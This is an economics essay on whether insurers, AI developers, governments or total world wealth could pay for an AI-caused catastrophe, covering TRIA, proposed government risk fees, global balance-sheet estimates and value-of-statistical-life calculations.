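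Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) after insurers withdrew terrorism cover following the attacks of 11 September. The act requires insurers to offer this cover to businesses, and in return the government pays part of the claims. The government pays only if the Treasury certifies that an attack was terrorism and the industry's losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the types of insurance that TRIA covers. The government then pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20 percent.

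Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in those premiums and owes $700 million after an attack. The insurer pays the first $200 million. The government pays $400 million of the remaining $500 million, and the insurer pays the other $100 million. The government may later recover some of its share through a surcharge on everyone who buys that kind of insurance, and in some cases the surcharge must raise more than the government paid.

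Under TRIA, once insured losses in a year reach $100 billion, the government pays nothing more, and neither do insurers that have already paid their deductibles. In the Treasury's scenario of an attack on nuclear plants, with losses of over $240 billion, victims could receive as little as 42 cents for each dollar of insured loss. The programme has never paid out, because the Treasury has never certified an attack. In 2019 Congress extended it to the end of 2027. An accident caused by AI would not qualify, because TRIA covers only deliberate attacks meant to influence the government or the public.

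Both ceilings are far below what the US government can borrow. TRIA's $100 billion is about 0.3 percent of US GDP. Congress would probably vote to pay more after a disaster, but victims have no legal right to the extra money. An AI system could harm people anywhere, and victims in other countries would have an even weaker claim.

### Government as the insurer of last resort for AI

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) makes the most detailed proposal for a government to insure AI risks. It covers catastrophes too large for any private insurer, including human extinction. AI developers would have to join a government programme that takes on these risks, and each would pay a yearly fee based on how dangerous its work is.

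The fee could make a developer more careful even if the government could never pay for the disaster. In the earlier example of a company worth $1 trillion, a disaster would cause $100 trillion of harm, and spending $x billion on safety reduces its probability to 0.001/x. Suppose the yearly fee equals the expected harm.

| Spending on safety | Chance of disaster | Fee | Total cost to the company |
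|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | $100 billion | $101 billion |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| $20 billion | 0.005% | $5 billion | $25 billion |

With the fee, the company does best by spending $10 billion, which is also the best amount for society, instead of the $1 billion it would otherwise spend. The fee works because the company pays it before a disaster, while the company still has money and there is still a government to collect it. That timing makes the fee more like a tax on risk than like insurance.

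The result depends on a correct estimate of the risk. If the official estimate were a hundred times too low, the company would spend $1 billion, the same as with no fee. Trout suggests surveying experts, including the developers' own staff, and paying them with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer. Experts earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted, which under certain assumptions makes honesty the best strategy. But honest opinions can still be wrong, and experts whose employers would pay the fee have a reason to coordinate on a low answer.

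Trout would spend the fees on safety research that developers need. Developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the programme would add more public money to projects with many contributors. This could help fund shared research that competing developers neglect.

In a companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes rules modelled on those for nuclear power, for catastrophes that insurers could partly cover. Developers would be strictly liable up to a limit and would have to insure that amount.

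The main objection to government cover is that it subsidizes risk. A company that pays nothing for harm above a ceiling has less reason to prevent it, and can sell its product too cheaply. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the Price-Anderson ceiling on nuclear liability was a subsidy worth about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the method in 1998 and got about a tenth of that. The estimates differ because they depend on the probability of accidents far worse than any in the US record.

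The liability ceiling matters more for AI developers than for most companies because they have so much to lose. If the $1 trillion company's ceiling were $16.3 billion, about the same as Price-Anderson's, it would consider only losses up to that amount when deciding how much to spend on safety. It would do best to spend about $130 million instead of $1 billion, and the chance of disaster would rise from 0.1 percent to about 0.8 percent. A ceiling above the company's assets would do almost no harm, because the company already ignores losses larger than its assets. Inspectors could force a company with a low ceiling to spend more, as they do at nuclear plants, but then safety would depend on the inspectors rather than on the company's liability.

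Supporters of a government programme reply that taxpayers already carry this risk without being paid for it. A government would probably help victims of a large AI disaster whatever it had said beforehand, and it might rescue a developer that other companies relied on. In November 2025, after an OpenAI executive suggested that the government could support the company's borrowing for data centres, the White House adviser David Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Lenders have often profited by ignoring similar statements in the past. If the government would step in anyway, charging developers a fee would at least make them contribute to the cost.

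That reply holds only if the fee stays close to the real risk, and governments have found this difficult. TRIA charges insurers nothing in advance. The US flood insurance programme charges premiums, but it has kept many below the expected cost of the damage, partly to protect people who already lived in dangerous places. Congress voted in 2012 to raise premiums, then reversed much of the increase two years later when homeowners complained. In 2017 it cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt to the Treasury, leaving more than $20 billion. AI developers would have at least as much influence over their fees as those homeowners had over their premiums, and AI risk is much harder to measure than flood risk.

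## World wealth as an upper limit

Governments, companies and insurers get their money from people who own things or earn incomes, so the world's total wealth limits what they could together pay at one time. The world's yearly output limits how quickly people could replace what a catastrophe destroyed.

### How the world's balance sheet adds up

Economists build a balance sheet for the world by adding up the assets and liabilities of every household, company and government. Nearly all financial assets cancel out, because each one is somebody else's liability.

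Suppose a household owns a house worth 60 and all the shares of an insurer, worth 40. The insurer has put its money into government bonds, and the government has spent that money on a bridge.

| | Real assets | Financial assets | Liabilities | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 60 (house) | 40 (shares) | 0 | 100 |
| Insurer | 0 | 40 (bonds) | 40 (shares) | 0 |
| Government | 40 (bridge) | 0 | 40 (bonds) | 0 |
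| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 | 100 |

The assets add up to 180, but 80 of that is claims these three have on each other. The remaining 100 is the value of the house and the bridge. This kind of balance sheet counts shares as something a company owes to its owners, so the insurer's net worth is zero even though its own accounts would show equity of 40.

If a flood destroys the bridge, the government still owes 40 on the bonds. Whether it taxes the household to repay them or defaults, the household ends up with 60. This loss is easy to miss because the household still has its shares and the insurer still has its bonds right after the flood.

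The consulting firm McKinsey published estimates for the whole world in July 2026.

| End of 2025 | $ trillion |
|---|---|
| Real assets, such as property, infrastructure and machinery | 620 |
| Financial assets outside the financial sector | Roughly 620 |
| Financial assets of banks, insurers and funds | 550 |
| All assets | Nearly 1,800 |
| Net wealth | 600 |
| Part of net wealth that households own | 570 |

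Net wealth should equal real assets, as in the example. The $20 trillion difference is small for an estimate of this kind, and probably arises because countries' records of what they owe each other do not match. $600 trillion divided among eight billion people is $75,000 each.

Household wealth can grow while the world's total wealth stays the same. If the insurer's shares rise to 50 while it still owns bonds worth 40, the household's wealth rises to 110, the insurer's net worth falls to minus 10, and the total stays at 100. Something like this has happened in the United States, where McKinsey finds that company shares are worth 2.4 times the companies' net assets. In most other countries the ratio is about 1. US companies earn unusually high profits, but their share prices also depend on profits continuing to grow faster than the economy.

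### A second estimate

The Swiss bank UBS makes its own estimate of personal wealth in its *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026), which covers 56 markets and divides their adults into four wealth bands.

| Wealth per adult | Number of adults | Total wealth ($ trillion) | Share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $10,000 | 1.62 billion | 3.2 | 0.6% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 1.58 billion | 63.2 | 12.2% |
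| $100,000 to $1 million | 588 million | 200.7 | 38.8% |
| Above $1 million | 58 million | 250.6 | 48.4% |
| All | 3.85 billion | 517.7 | 100% |

UBS's total is $52 trillion below McKinsey's figure for households, mostly because UBS covers only 56 markets. UBS estimates that these markets have over 92 percent of the world's wealth. If they had exactly 92 percent, the world total would be $563 trillion, about 1 percent below McKinsey's. UBS also leaves out state pensions unless governments have set aside the money for them.

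Such close agreement is partly luck. McKinsey estimates that household wealth grew by 7.3 percent in 2025, while UBS estimates 10.8 percent. UBS's regional table adds up to only $492 trillion because it lists $185 trillion for the Americas, although their stated share of 40.6 percent would be about $210 trillion. The euro also rose by almost 9 percent against the dollar in 2025, so a house in France whose price in euros did not change still added to world wealth measured in dollars. These discrepancies and currency effects are too small to change the order of magnitude.

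### Human and natural capital

The World Bank uses a wider definition of wealth that includes people's ability to work (human capital) and the value of nature. Lange, Herrera and Naikal (2021), in *Global and Regional Trends in Wealth, 1995–2018*, put this total at $1,152 trillion in 2018, which was 13 times the world's output that year (Conversable Economist, *World wealth human physical and natural*, 2022). If the ratio has stayed the same, the total for 2025 would be about $1.6 quadrillion. McKinsey's figure for all assets is close to this only by coincidence, since it counts financial claims and leaves out human capital.

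Human capital made up 64 percent of the 2018 total, or about $740 trillion. After changing some of its methods, the World Bank gave the following shares for 2020 in *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024* (2024).

| Type of wealth | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Human capital | 60% |
| Produced capital, such as buildings, roads and machines | 32% |
| Renewable natural capital, such as farmland and forests | 6% |
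| Nonrenewable natural capital, such as oil and metals | 2% |

The World Bank defines human capital as the present value of the labour force's future earnings. At an interest rate of 4 percent, a nurse who will earn $40,000 a year for 35 years has human capital of about $750,000. She cannot hand that sum over to a victim, because she cannot legally sell the rest of her working life and she needs most of each year's pay to live on. At most, she can give up part of her income as she earns it, as happens when a government taxes her to repay its debts. Adding human capital to what governments can borrow would therefore count the same earnings twice.

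Human capital is also lost when people die. An event that killed a tenth of the world's workers would destroy roughly a tenth of the world's human capital at the same time as the survivors needed help.

Some natural capital is easier to transfer. Owners can sell farmland, which makes up 73 percent of renewable natural capital. But a mangrove swamp that protects a town from storms cannot protect a town elsewhere, and oil underground is worth money only if people will want to buy it in the future. The World Bank also leaves out many natural assets, including the atmosphere and the high seas, and does not value water separately.

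The choice of definition has little effect on comparisons with civilization-scale harm, because even $1.6 quadrillion is only 2.7 times McKinsey's $600 trillion.

### Why the layers cannot be added together

The capital of insurers, AI companies and governments' lenders is already part of the world's wealth.

| Layer | Amount ($ trillion) | Whose wealth it is | World wealth as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
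| Reinsurance capital (Aon) | 0.8 | Reinsurers' shareholders and catastrophe bondholders | 750 |
| Equity of all insurers | About 5 | Shareholders, and customers of mutuals | 120 |
| Market value of six frontier AI developers | 11.7 to 14.4 | Shareholders | 42 to 51 |
| Government debt | 119 | Bondholders, including banks and pension funds | 5 |

Adding these four amounts to the $600 trillion would give about $740 trillion, but the world would have no more to pay with. The layers also overlap. A pensioner may own part of a fund that owns shares in an insurer that owns government bonds. If the government defaults, the insurer loses equity, the fund loses value, and the pensioner bears one loss that passes through three balance sheets.

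Government debt is what governments already owe, so it doesn't measure how much they could pay. A government that borrowed another $30 trillion after a catastrophe would have to get it from savers, whose wealth is already counted in the world total.

When a loss affects everybody, the victims may also own the company that has to compensate them. Suppose two people each lose 30, and a company they own equally pays each of them 30. The company is now worth 60 less, so each person's shares fall by 30, which cancels the payment.

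### What the world's assets would sell for

Estimates of world wealth, like market capitalization, rely on prices that hold only while few owners want to sell.

Even ordinary forced sales bring in less money than voluntary ones. In *Forced Sales and House Prices* (2011), John Campbell, Stefano Giglio and Parag Pathak found that foreclosed houses in Massachusetts sold for about 27 percent less than similar houses. Todd Pulvino's *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?* (1998) found that US airlines with little room to borrow sold used aircraft at a discount of about 14 percent when the industry was doing badly, but at no discount when it was doing well. The natural buyers of an aircraft are other airlines, which are also short of money in a bad year. In both studies, most of the economy was still working and there were buyers who could afford the assets.

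A simple model shows how falling prices limit what a sale can raise. Suppose owners of world wealth W try to sell a fraction q of it at once, and this lowers the price by a fraction b × q. They raise

q × (1 − b × q) × W

The sale raises the most money, W / (4b), when q = 1 / (2b), at which point prices have halved. Selling more raises less money, because the fall in price outweighs the extra sales.

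| b | Share of wealth sold | Most the sale can raise ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 150 |
| 2 | 25% | 75 |
| 5 | 10% | 30 |

Nobody knows the right value of b, because people have never tried to sell a large share of the world's assets at once. The model also overstates how much money such a sale would raise, since it assumes some buyers do not need their money for their own losses.

Households would not have to sell everything they gave up, because about 20 percent of their wealth, or roughly $115 trillion, is in cash and bank deposits, according to McKinsey. A loss of a tenth of world wealth would be $60 trillion, and these holdings are nearly twice that. But victims would want to spend the money on houses, hospitals and food, and the world can produce only a limited amount of these in a year. If they tried to spend $60 trillion quickly, much of it would go on higher prices.

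Most other assets take longer to sell. UBS counts almost half of Americans' net wealth as liquid, meaning easy to sell or spend, but only about a quarter in the least liquid market it compares. It counts shares as liquid, though one person can sell them in a minute and all owners may not be able to do so at once.

Land and buildings are about half of household wealth, and most of their value comes from what is around them. The price of a house is roughly

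price = yearly rent / (r − g)

where r is the return that investors want and g is the rate at which they expect the rent to grow. A house that earns $20,000 a year is worth $500,000 if r is 5 percent and g is 1 percent. If the local employers close, the rent might halve and investors might expect it to fall by 1 percent a year. The house would then be worth about $167,000, a third of its old price, without a scratch on it. In the extreme case the price falls to nothing. Most of the apartment blocks in Pripyat were still standing after the 1986 accident at the nearby Chernobyl nuclear plant, but nobody could live in them.

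Much of the recent growth in wealth came from higher prices. McKinsey attributes only 20 percent of the $40 trillion increase in household wealth in 2025, or $8 trillion, to new investment in houses, factories, machines and other real assets, after subtracting wear and tear. Shares accounted for 57 percent of the increase and property for 15 percent, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune. A rise in the price of a house can help its owner pay a debt, but the house still shelters the same number of people.

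Those gains could disappear without a catastrophe. McKinsey's *Household wealth watch* puts household wealth at 4.8 times the world's yearly output in 2025. In 2000 it was $130 trillion, about 3.8 times output. A return to that ratio would remove nearly $120 trillion, a fifth of household wealth, without any physical destruction. Axios' *The world is richer than ever* calls a worldwide fall in asset prices, like those of 2002 and 2008, the most worrying of several ways today's high prices could end.

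Someone would also have to collect the money to pay a $60 trillion bill. The 3.2 billion adults in UBS's two lowest wealth bands together own $66 trillion, so the bill would take nearly everything they have. Collecting it from millionaires alone would take 24 percent of their wealth. About 30 percent of the world's household wealth is in the United States and 13 percent is in China, and no authority can tax both countries. Victims elsewhere would depend on what those two governments chose to give.

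### How many years a loss would take to replace

After a catastrophe destroys real assets, people can replace them only from what they produce. McKinsey's ratio implies that world output was about $119 trillion in 2025, so the world's net wealth equals about five years of output. Most of that output goes on food, healthcare, transport and other things that people use up within the year.

The IMF estimates that the world saves a little over a quarter of its output, about $32 trillion a year. Most of this goes to replacing roads, buildings and machines as they wear out, so the $8 trillion of new investment in 2025 is a better guide to how much the world normally adds to its wealth.

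In an emergency, governments can redirect much more. The economic historian Mark Harrison, in *The Economics of World War II* (1998), puts military spending in 1943 at about 42 percent of national income in the United States, 55 percent in Britain and 70 percent in Germany. These shares would be somewhat lower if measured against GDP, which is larger than national income. Britain and Germany also drew on supplies from abroad, which the world cannot do. It is therefore optimistic to assume that the world could redirect 40 percent of its output, which would provide about $48 trillion a year.

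The time to replace a loss is its size divided by the amount available each year. The table shows this time for a loss of 10 percent of world wealth, or $60 trillion.

| Source of the money | $ trillion a year | Years if output is unchanged | Years if output and the yearly amount both halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| New investment at the 2025 rate | 8 | 7.5 | 15 |
| All saving | 32 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Wartime effort (40% of output) | 48 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

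The 7.5 years is probably the most realistic of these figures for a catastrophe that leaves the economy working. Even then, the world would only have regained its earlier wealth, and would have missed seven and a half years of normal growth. Putting all saving into rebuilding would be faster, but only because nobody would be repairing anything else. The wartime figure assumes that workers and factories can switch to rebuilding at once, but a shortage of builders or cement could slow the work a great deal.

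The last column is too optimistic, because people have to eat before they can rebuild. A wartime effort that takes 40 percent of output leaves 60 percent, or about $71 trillion, for everything else. Suppose people need at least that much. If output falls by 10 percent, to $107 trillion, the amount left for rebuilding falls by a quarter, to $36 trillion, and replacing the loss takes 1.7 years. If output falls by 40 percent, nothing is left for rebuilding. The true minimum is lower, since people can survive on much less than they consume today, but the world still could not rebuild if output fell below it.

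Japan's recovery after 1945 shows that a country can rebuild from a loss larger than 10 percent. A Japanese government agency estimated that the war had destroyed about a quarter of the country's physical wealth, and by the mid-1950s output per person was back at its prewar level. But most of Japan's skilled workers had survived, and the United States sent food and raw materials and later bought Japanese goods.

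## Civilization-scale harm in dollars and its distance from available capital

The rebuilding estimates cover only destroyed property. In a catastrophe that killed a large share of humanity, deaths would be most of the harm, and comparing them with available capital requires a dollar value for each death. Governments use such a value when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

### The value of a statistical life

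Suppose a dangerous road junction gives each of a town's 10,000 residents a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying there next year, and each would pay $1,420 to have it fixed. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life (VSL). Each resident would be paying for a small reduction in risk, not putting a price on their own life or a neighbour's.

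Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to find out what people would pay for safety. Researchers can ask them, or study their choices, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they get for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wage data, and European agencies tend to rely on surveys.

The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, according to the table of yearly values in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The figure rises with prices and real incomes, and was $9.1 million for 2012 and $13.7 million for 2024. For 2021, the department used a central value of $11.8 million and a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, which spans less than half an order of magnitude.

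Multiplying $14.2 million by the world's 8.2 billion people gives $116 quadrillion, more than 900 years of current world output. The 2024 value would give $112 quadrillion.

### Adjusting for income

Applying the US figure to everyone assumes that a farmer in Malawi would pay as much as an American to avoid the same risk. Few people in poor countries could. Economists therefore often scale the value to income:

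value in a country = US value × (the country's income per person / US income per person)^e

The exponent e measures how strongly the value depends on income. If e is 1, the value is half as high in a country with half the income. US output is about $96,000 per person and world output about $15,400, so the average value worldwide would be $2.3 million and the total for everyone would be $19 quadrillion.

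Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, reports that income per person and the value of a statistical life are both about half as high in Europe as in the United States, which fits an exponent of 1. Pindyck and Martin (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, cite estimates of 0.5 to 0.6, which would give a total of $39–47 quadrillion if everyone had the world's average income. Because incomes are unequal, the true total is somewhat lower. It cannot fall below $4.8 quadrillion, the value for 340 million Americans alone, however little the formula assigns to poorer countries.

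The adjustment reflects what people can afford, not how much their lives matter. US agencies do not apply it within the United States, where they use the same value for rich and poor people. Actual compensation tends to be closer to the adjusted figure. For example, the US government's fund for victims of 11 September paid families an average of about $2.1 million per death.

### Valuing lost output instead

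Another approach ignores the value of life and counts only the goods and services that a catastrophe would prevent people from producing. If output falls permanently, the loss in today's money is

loss = share of output lost × yearly output / (r − g)

Here r is the discount rate on future income and g is the growth rate of output. The table uses the IMF's figure of $126.3 trillion for yearly world output.

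| Share of output lost for good | r − g of 1 point | r − g of 3 points | r − g of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.5 quadrillion | $0.8 quadrillion | $0.5 quadrillion |
| 60% | $7.6 quadrillion | $2.5 quadrillion | $1.5 quadrillion |
| 100% | $12.6 quadrillion | $4.2 quadrillion | $2.5 quadrillion |

With a gap of 3 points, about 70 percent of each loss comes from the next 40 years.

If output fell by 20 percent for ten years and then recovered, rather than falling permanently, the loss at a 3-point gap would be about $215 trillion, a quarter of the figure in the table. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, distinguishes extinction from other disasters by whether recovery is possible in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He multiplies the welfare of each future year by a term that equals 1 while humanity survives and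 0 afterwards. A war or depression lowers welfare for some years, but extinction reduces it to zero in every later year.

These totals are lower than those based on the value of a statistical life, because people value staying alive at more than their earnings. Pindyck and Martin report that studies typically put that value at 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime income or consumption. Adding lost output to the value of lost lives would count some harm twice, since the people who died would have produced and consumed much of that output.

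### Posner's $600 trillion

The US judge and legal scholar Richard Posner published a much lower total for extinction in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, sets out the calculation. Posner took 6 billion deaths, doubled the number to allow for lost future lives, and multiplied by $50,000 per life to get $600 trillion.

The $50,000 is about a hundredth of the value economists normally use. Posner accepted the normal value for ordinary risks but proposed dividing it by 100 when the chance of death was below one in a million, as it is each year for a giant asteroid. He argued that studies of people's choices do not cover such small risks, that people tend to ignore them, and that willingness to pay is already known to follow a different pattern when risks are very large.

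Parson finds none of this persuasive. At $5 million per life, removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth only $5, so researchers could hardly observe people's choices about it. People ignore some tiny risks but overestimate others that they dread or that are unfamiliar. The pattern of willingness to pay changes only at risks above roughly 1 in 1,000, which has no bearing on risks below one in a million.

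The cut also leads to strange results when Posner's estimates are compared. The plague figures come from Reason magazine's report on a talk he gave.

| Catastrophe | Deaths | Value per life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid 10 km wide | 6 billion, doubled | $50,000 | $600 trillion |
| Asteroid 2 km wide | 1.5 billion | $2 million | $3 quadrillion |
| Engineered plague in the United States | 100 million | $7 million, plus $300 trillion in total for pain and suffering | $1 quadrillion |

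By these figures, killing a quarter of humanity would cost five times as much as killing all of it. According to Parson, a conventional value of life would multiply Posner's $600 trillion by 40 to 100, to between $24 quadrillion and $60 quadrillion. Posner's total is best read as a lower bound. He wanted to show that governments should spend more on preventing extinction, and he had reason to choose a low number because a case that holds at $600 trillion also holds at any higher figure.

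Counting future generations in full would raise any of these totals by an amount that depends on the discount rate. With no discounting, 3 quadrillion future people at $50,000 each come to $150 quintillion, according to RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020).

### Smaller catastrophes

Estimates for less extreme events help show how large these numbers are. Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have modelled several disasters that would spread through the world economy. In October 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost of COVID-19 to the United States.

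| Event | Estimated cost ($ trillion) | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on payment systems | 3.5 | World output lost over five years |
| Extreme weather that causes food and water shortages | 5 | World output lost over five years |
| War that disrupts world trade | 14.5 | World output lost over five years |
| COVID-19 in the United States | 16 | Lost output, deaths and poor health |

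Even the war scenario would cost only about 2 percent of what the world normally produces in five years, but that is 18 times the combined capital of the world's reinsurers.

The Lloyd's scenarios put no value on lives. Cutler and Summers did, but their $16 trillion estimate now looks low. They assumed 625,000 COVID-19 deaths at $7 million each, and Shulman and Thornley point out that the United States has since confirmed more than 1.2 million. At $14.2 million each, those deaths alone would come to $17 trillion. The $116 quadrillion value of the lives of everyone in the world is still about 7,000 times the $16 trillion estimate.

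### Can a price for small risks value everyone's death?

The main objection to the $116 quadrillion is that it applies a price for tiny risks to certain death. Pindyck and Martin's formula for the value of a statistical life shows why this is a problem:

V = (u(w) − v(w)) / ((1 − p) × u′(w) + p × v′(w))

- w is the person's wealth
- p is the risk of death the person already faces
- u(w) is their well-being if they live, and v(w) is what they get from their wealth if they die, for example from leaving it to their children
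- u′(w) and v′(w) are the extra well-being from one more dollar in each case

The numerator is what the person would lose by dying. The denominator is what a dollar is worth to them, given that they may not live to spend it. If money is worth nothing to them after death, V is twice as high when p is 50 percent as when p is close to zero, and ten times as high when p is 90 percent.

A person who is likely to die will pay much more for each reduction in risk, but only until their money runs out. Someone with $300,000 cannot pay $14.2 million to escape certain death, and might refuse any sum offered in exchange for dying. The $14.2 million figure therefore measures neither what people would pay to avoid certain death nor what they would accept in exchange for it, which are far apart. One number can stand for both when the risk is small, because the two amounts are then close together.

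The values of a whole population can also add up to more than it could ever pay. Pindyck and Martin note that the total for a country can easily exceed 40 years of its projected GDP. For the United States, the $4.8 quadrillion is nearly 150 years of current GDP, so it can't be what Americans would be willing to pay.

In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) use the value of a statistical life for pandemics. They argue that this is reasonable because even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. To avoid impossible totals, they measure the benefit of averting a pandemic as the share of consumption that society would give up, which cannot exceed 100 percent. They find that society should be willing to give up more than 10 percent of its consumption, now and in the future, to avert major pandemics.

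Their 2017 paper converts deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption. With typical values, one person's death is as bad as an 88 percent fall in that person's consumption. A pandemic that killed 5 percent of the population, about as deadly as the 1918 influenza, would be as bad as a 26 percent fall in everyone's consumption. Pindyck and Martin do not apply this to extinction, but by the same arithmetic it would be equivalent to a permanent 88 percent fall in everyone's consumption. If output stands in for consumption and r − g is 3 points, that loss is worth about $3.7 quadrillion, which is a thirtieth of $116 quadrillion but six times the world's wealth.

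### Using the value only to set priorities

Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem by valuing small reductions in risk instead of the catastrophe itself. They consider having the US government spend less than $400 billion over a decade on measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume the measures would reduce the probability of one by 0.1 percentage points.

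The population will be below 9 billion, so an average American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in a catastrophe. The measures would reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, or 1 in 1,800. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, it is worth $646 billion today at a 7 percent discount rate, well above the cost.

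A risk of 1 in 1,800 is small enough for the value of a statistical life to apply. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the measures reduce the risk by 0.1 points, which is a judgment with no data behind it. Under the other assumptions, the measures are worthwhile only if they reduce the risk by at least about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1.

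Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, also uses the value to decide how much to spend. At $10 million per life, an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. A risk of 1 percent is larger than those for which the value stays constant, so this first estimate is rough. But Jones's full model allows for the fact that giving up money hurts more as people have less of it left. In the model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

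s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, so s is also about 1.8 percent. Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. In a third of the runs, the best amount was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

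In a reply to Jones, Chevalier questions whether people value extinction as the sum of individual deaths. The United States has spent roughly $3 billion, on a generous estimate, to reduce the risk from asteroids. By Chevalier's rough calculation, that implies a value of only about $0.75 million per American life. At that value, the lives of everyone in the world would be worth about $6 quadrillion. But the low spending may not reflect what people want. The public may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and each country has a reason to let others pay for protection that benefits everyone.

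Shulman, Thornley and Jones give good reasons for using the value of a statistical life to guide spending on prevention. Their reasoning doesn't show that anyone would owe $116 quadrillion after a catastrophe, but the figure can still indicate the scale of the harm, as long as the comparison with capital also holds for lower valuations.

### How far each layer falls short

The table compares $116 quadrillion with the capital at each layer and gives the gap in orders of magnitude:

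gap = log₁₀(harm / capital)

| Layer | Headline sum ($ trillion) | Deliverable sum ($ trillion) | Harm as a multiple of headline sum | Gap from headline sum | Gap from deliverable sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinsurers | 0.8 | No estimate | 146,000 | 5.2 | |
| US property and casualty insurers | 1.21 | 0.43 | 96,000 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| All insurers | About 5 | No estimate | 23,000 | 4.4 | |
| A $3.4 trillion AI company | 3.4 | 1.94 | 34,000 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
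| Six frontier AI developers | 11.7 to 14.4 | No estimate | 8,100 to 10,000 | 3.9 to 4.0 | |
| US government | 24 to 32 | 5 | 3,600 to 4,900 | 3.6 to 3.7 | 4.4 |
| World wealth | 600 | 30 to 150 | 194 | 2.3 | 2.9 to 3.6 |

The reinsurance figure comes from Aon, as reported by Jimenez-Sanchez, and the world wealth figure comes from McKinsey. The headline figure for the US government is its estimated room to borrow more, as it stands before any catastrophe.

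The deliverable sums vary in quality. The figure for US insurers assumes a $600 billion catastrophe and could be higher for a larger one. The US government's $5 trillion is the cost of its pandemic relief, which may be well below what it could pay. The AI company's sum assumes a 40 percent fall in its value, and the range for world wealth comes from the simple model of a forced sale. Replacing headline sums with deliverable ones widens the gaps by 0.2 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, and the change can be largest for world wealth.

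### The death toll that would exhaust each layer

Dividing each sum by the value of a statistical life gives the number of deaths it could pay for. The last column gives the value per life at which each sum could pay for the deaths of all 8.2 billion people.

| Layer | Deaths at $14.2 million each | Deaths at $2.3 million each | Value per life that would cover everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinsurers | 56,000 | 350,000 | $98 |
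| A $3.4 trillion AI company | 240,000 | 1.5 million | $415 |
| All insurers | 350,000 | 2.2 million | $610 |
| US government | 1.7 to 2.3 million | 10 to 14 million | $2,900 to $3,900 |
| World wealth | 42 million | 260 million | $73,000 |

At the 2024 value of $13.7 million, the death tolls in the first column would be about 4 percent higher. Road accidents kill about 41,000 people a year in the United States. At the US value, reinsurers' capital would cover about 16 months of those deaths. The 42 million deaths that would exhaust the world's wealth are about 0.5 percent of humanity.

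A repeat of the 1918 influenza would go far beyond that. Martin and Pindyck put its death toll at 4 to 5 percent of the population of Europe and the United States. The same share of today's world population would be 330 to 410 million people. Valued at $14.2 million each, their deaths would come to eight to ten times the world's wealth. Yet the 1918 pandemic had little effect on GDP or survivors' consumption. Harm can exceed the world's wealth while leaving nearly all of it intact, because the total measures what the dead have lost, and their deaths need not destroy any property.

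The last column avoids most of the dispute about how to value extinction. Reinsurers could not pay for everyone's death if each life is worth more than $98, so this conclusion doesn't require accepting a value of $14.2 million or $2.3 million.

### What changes with the valuation

Multiplying or dividing the value of a life by ten changes every gap, and every death toll in the previous table, by a factor of ten. The order of the layers and the ratios between them stay the same.

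The next table shows the gap between the headline sum and the harm under several valuations of that harm. For the US government, it uses $28 trillion, the middle of the range.

| How the harm is valued | Harm ($ quadrillion) | Reinsurers | $3.4 trillion AI company | US government | World wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the US value of life | 1,164 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| US value of life | 116 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
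| Value of life scaled to income | 19 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| A tenth of the US value of life | 11.6 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| All output lost, r − g of 3 points | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Posner's total for extinction | 0.6 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Insurers and AI companies fall far short in every row. Even Posner's $600 trillion is 750 times reinsurers' capital and more than 170 times the value of the AI company. The US government also falls short in every row, though Posner's total is only about 20 times what it could borrow.

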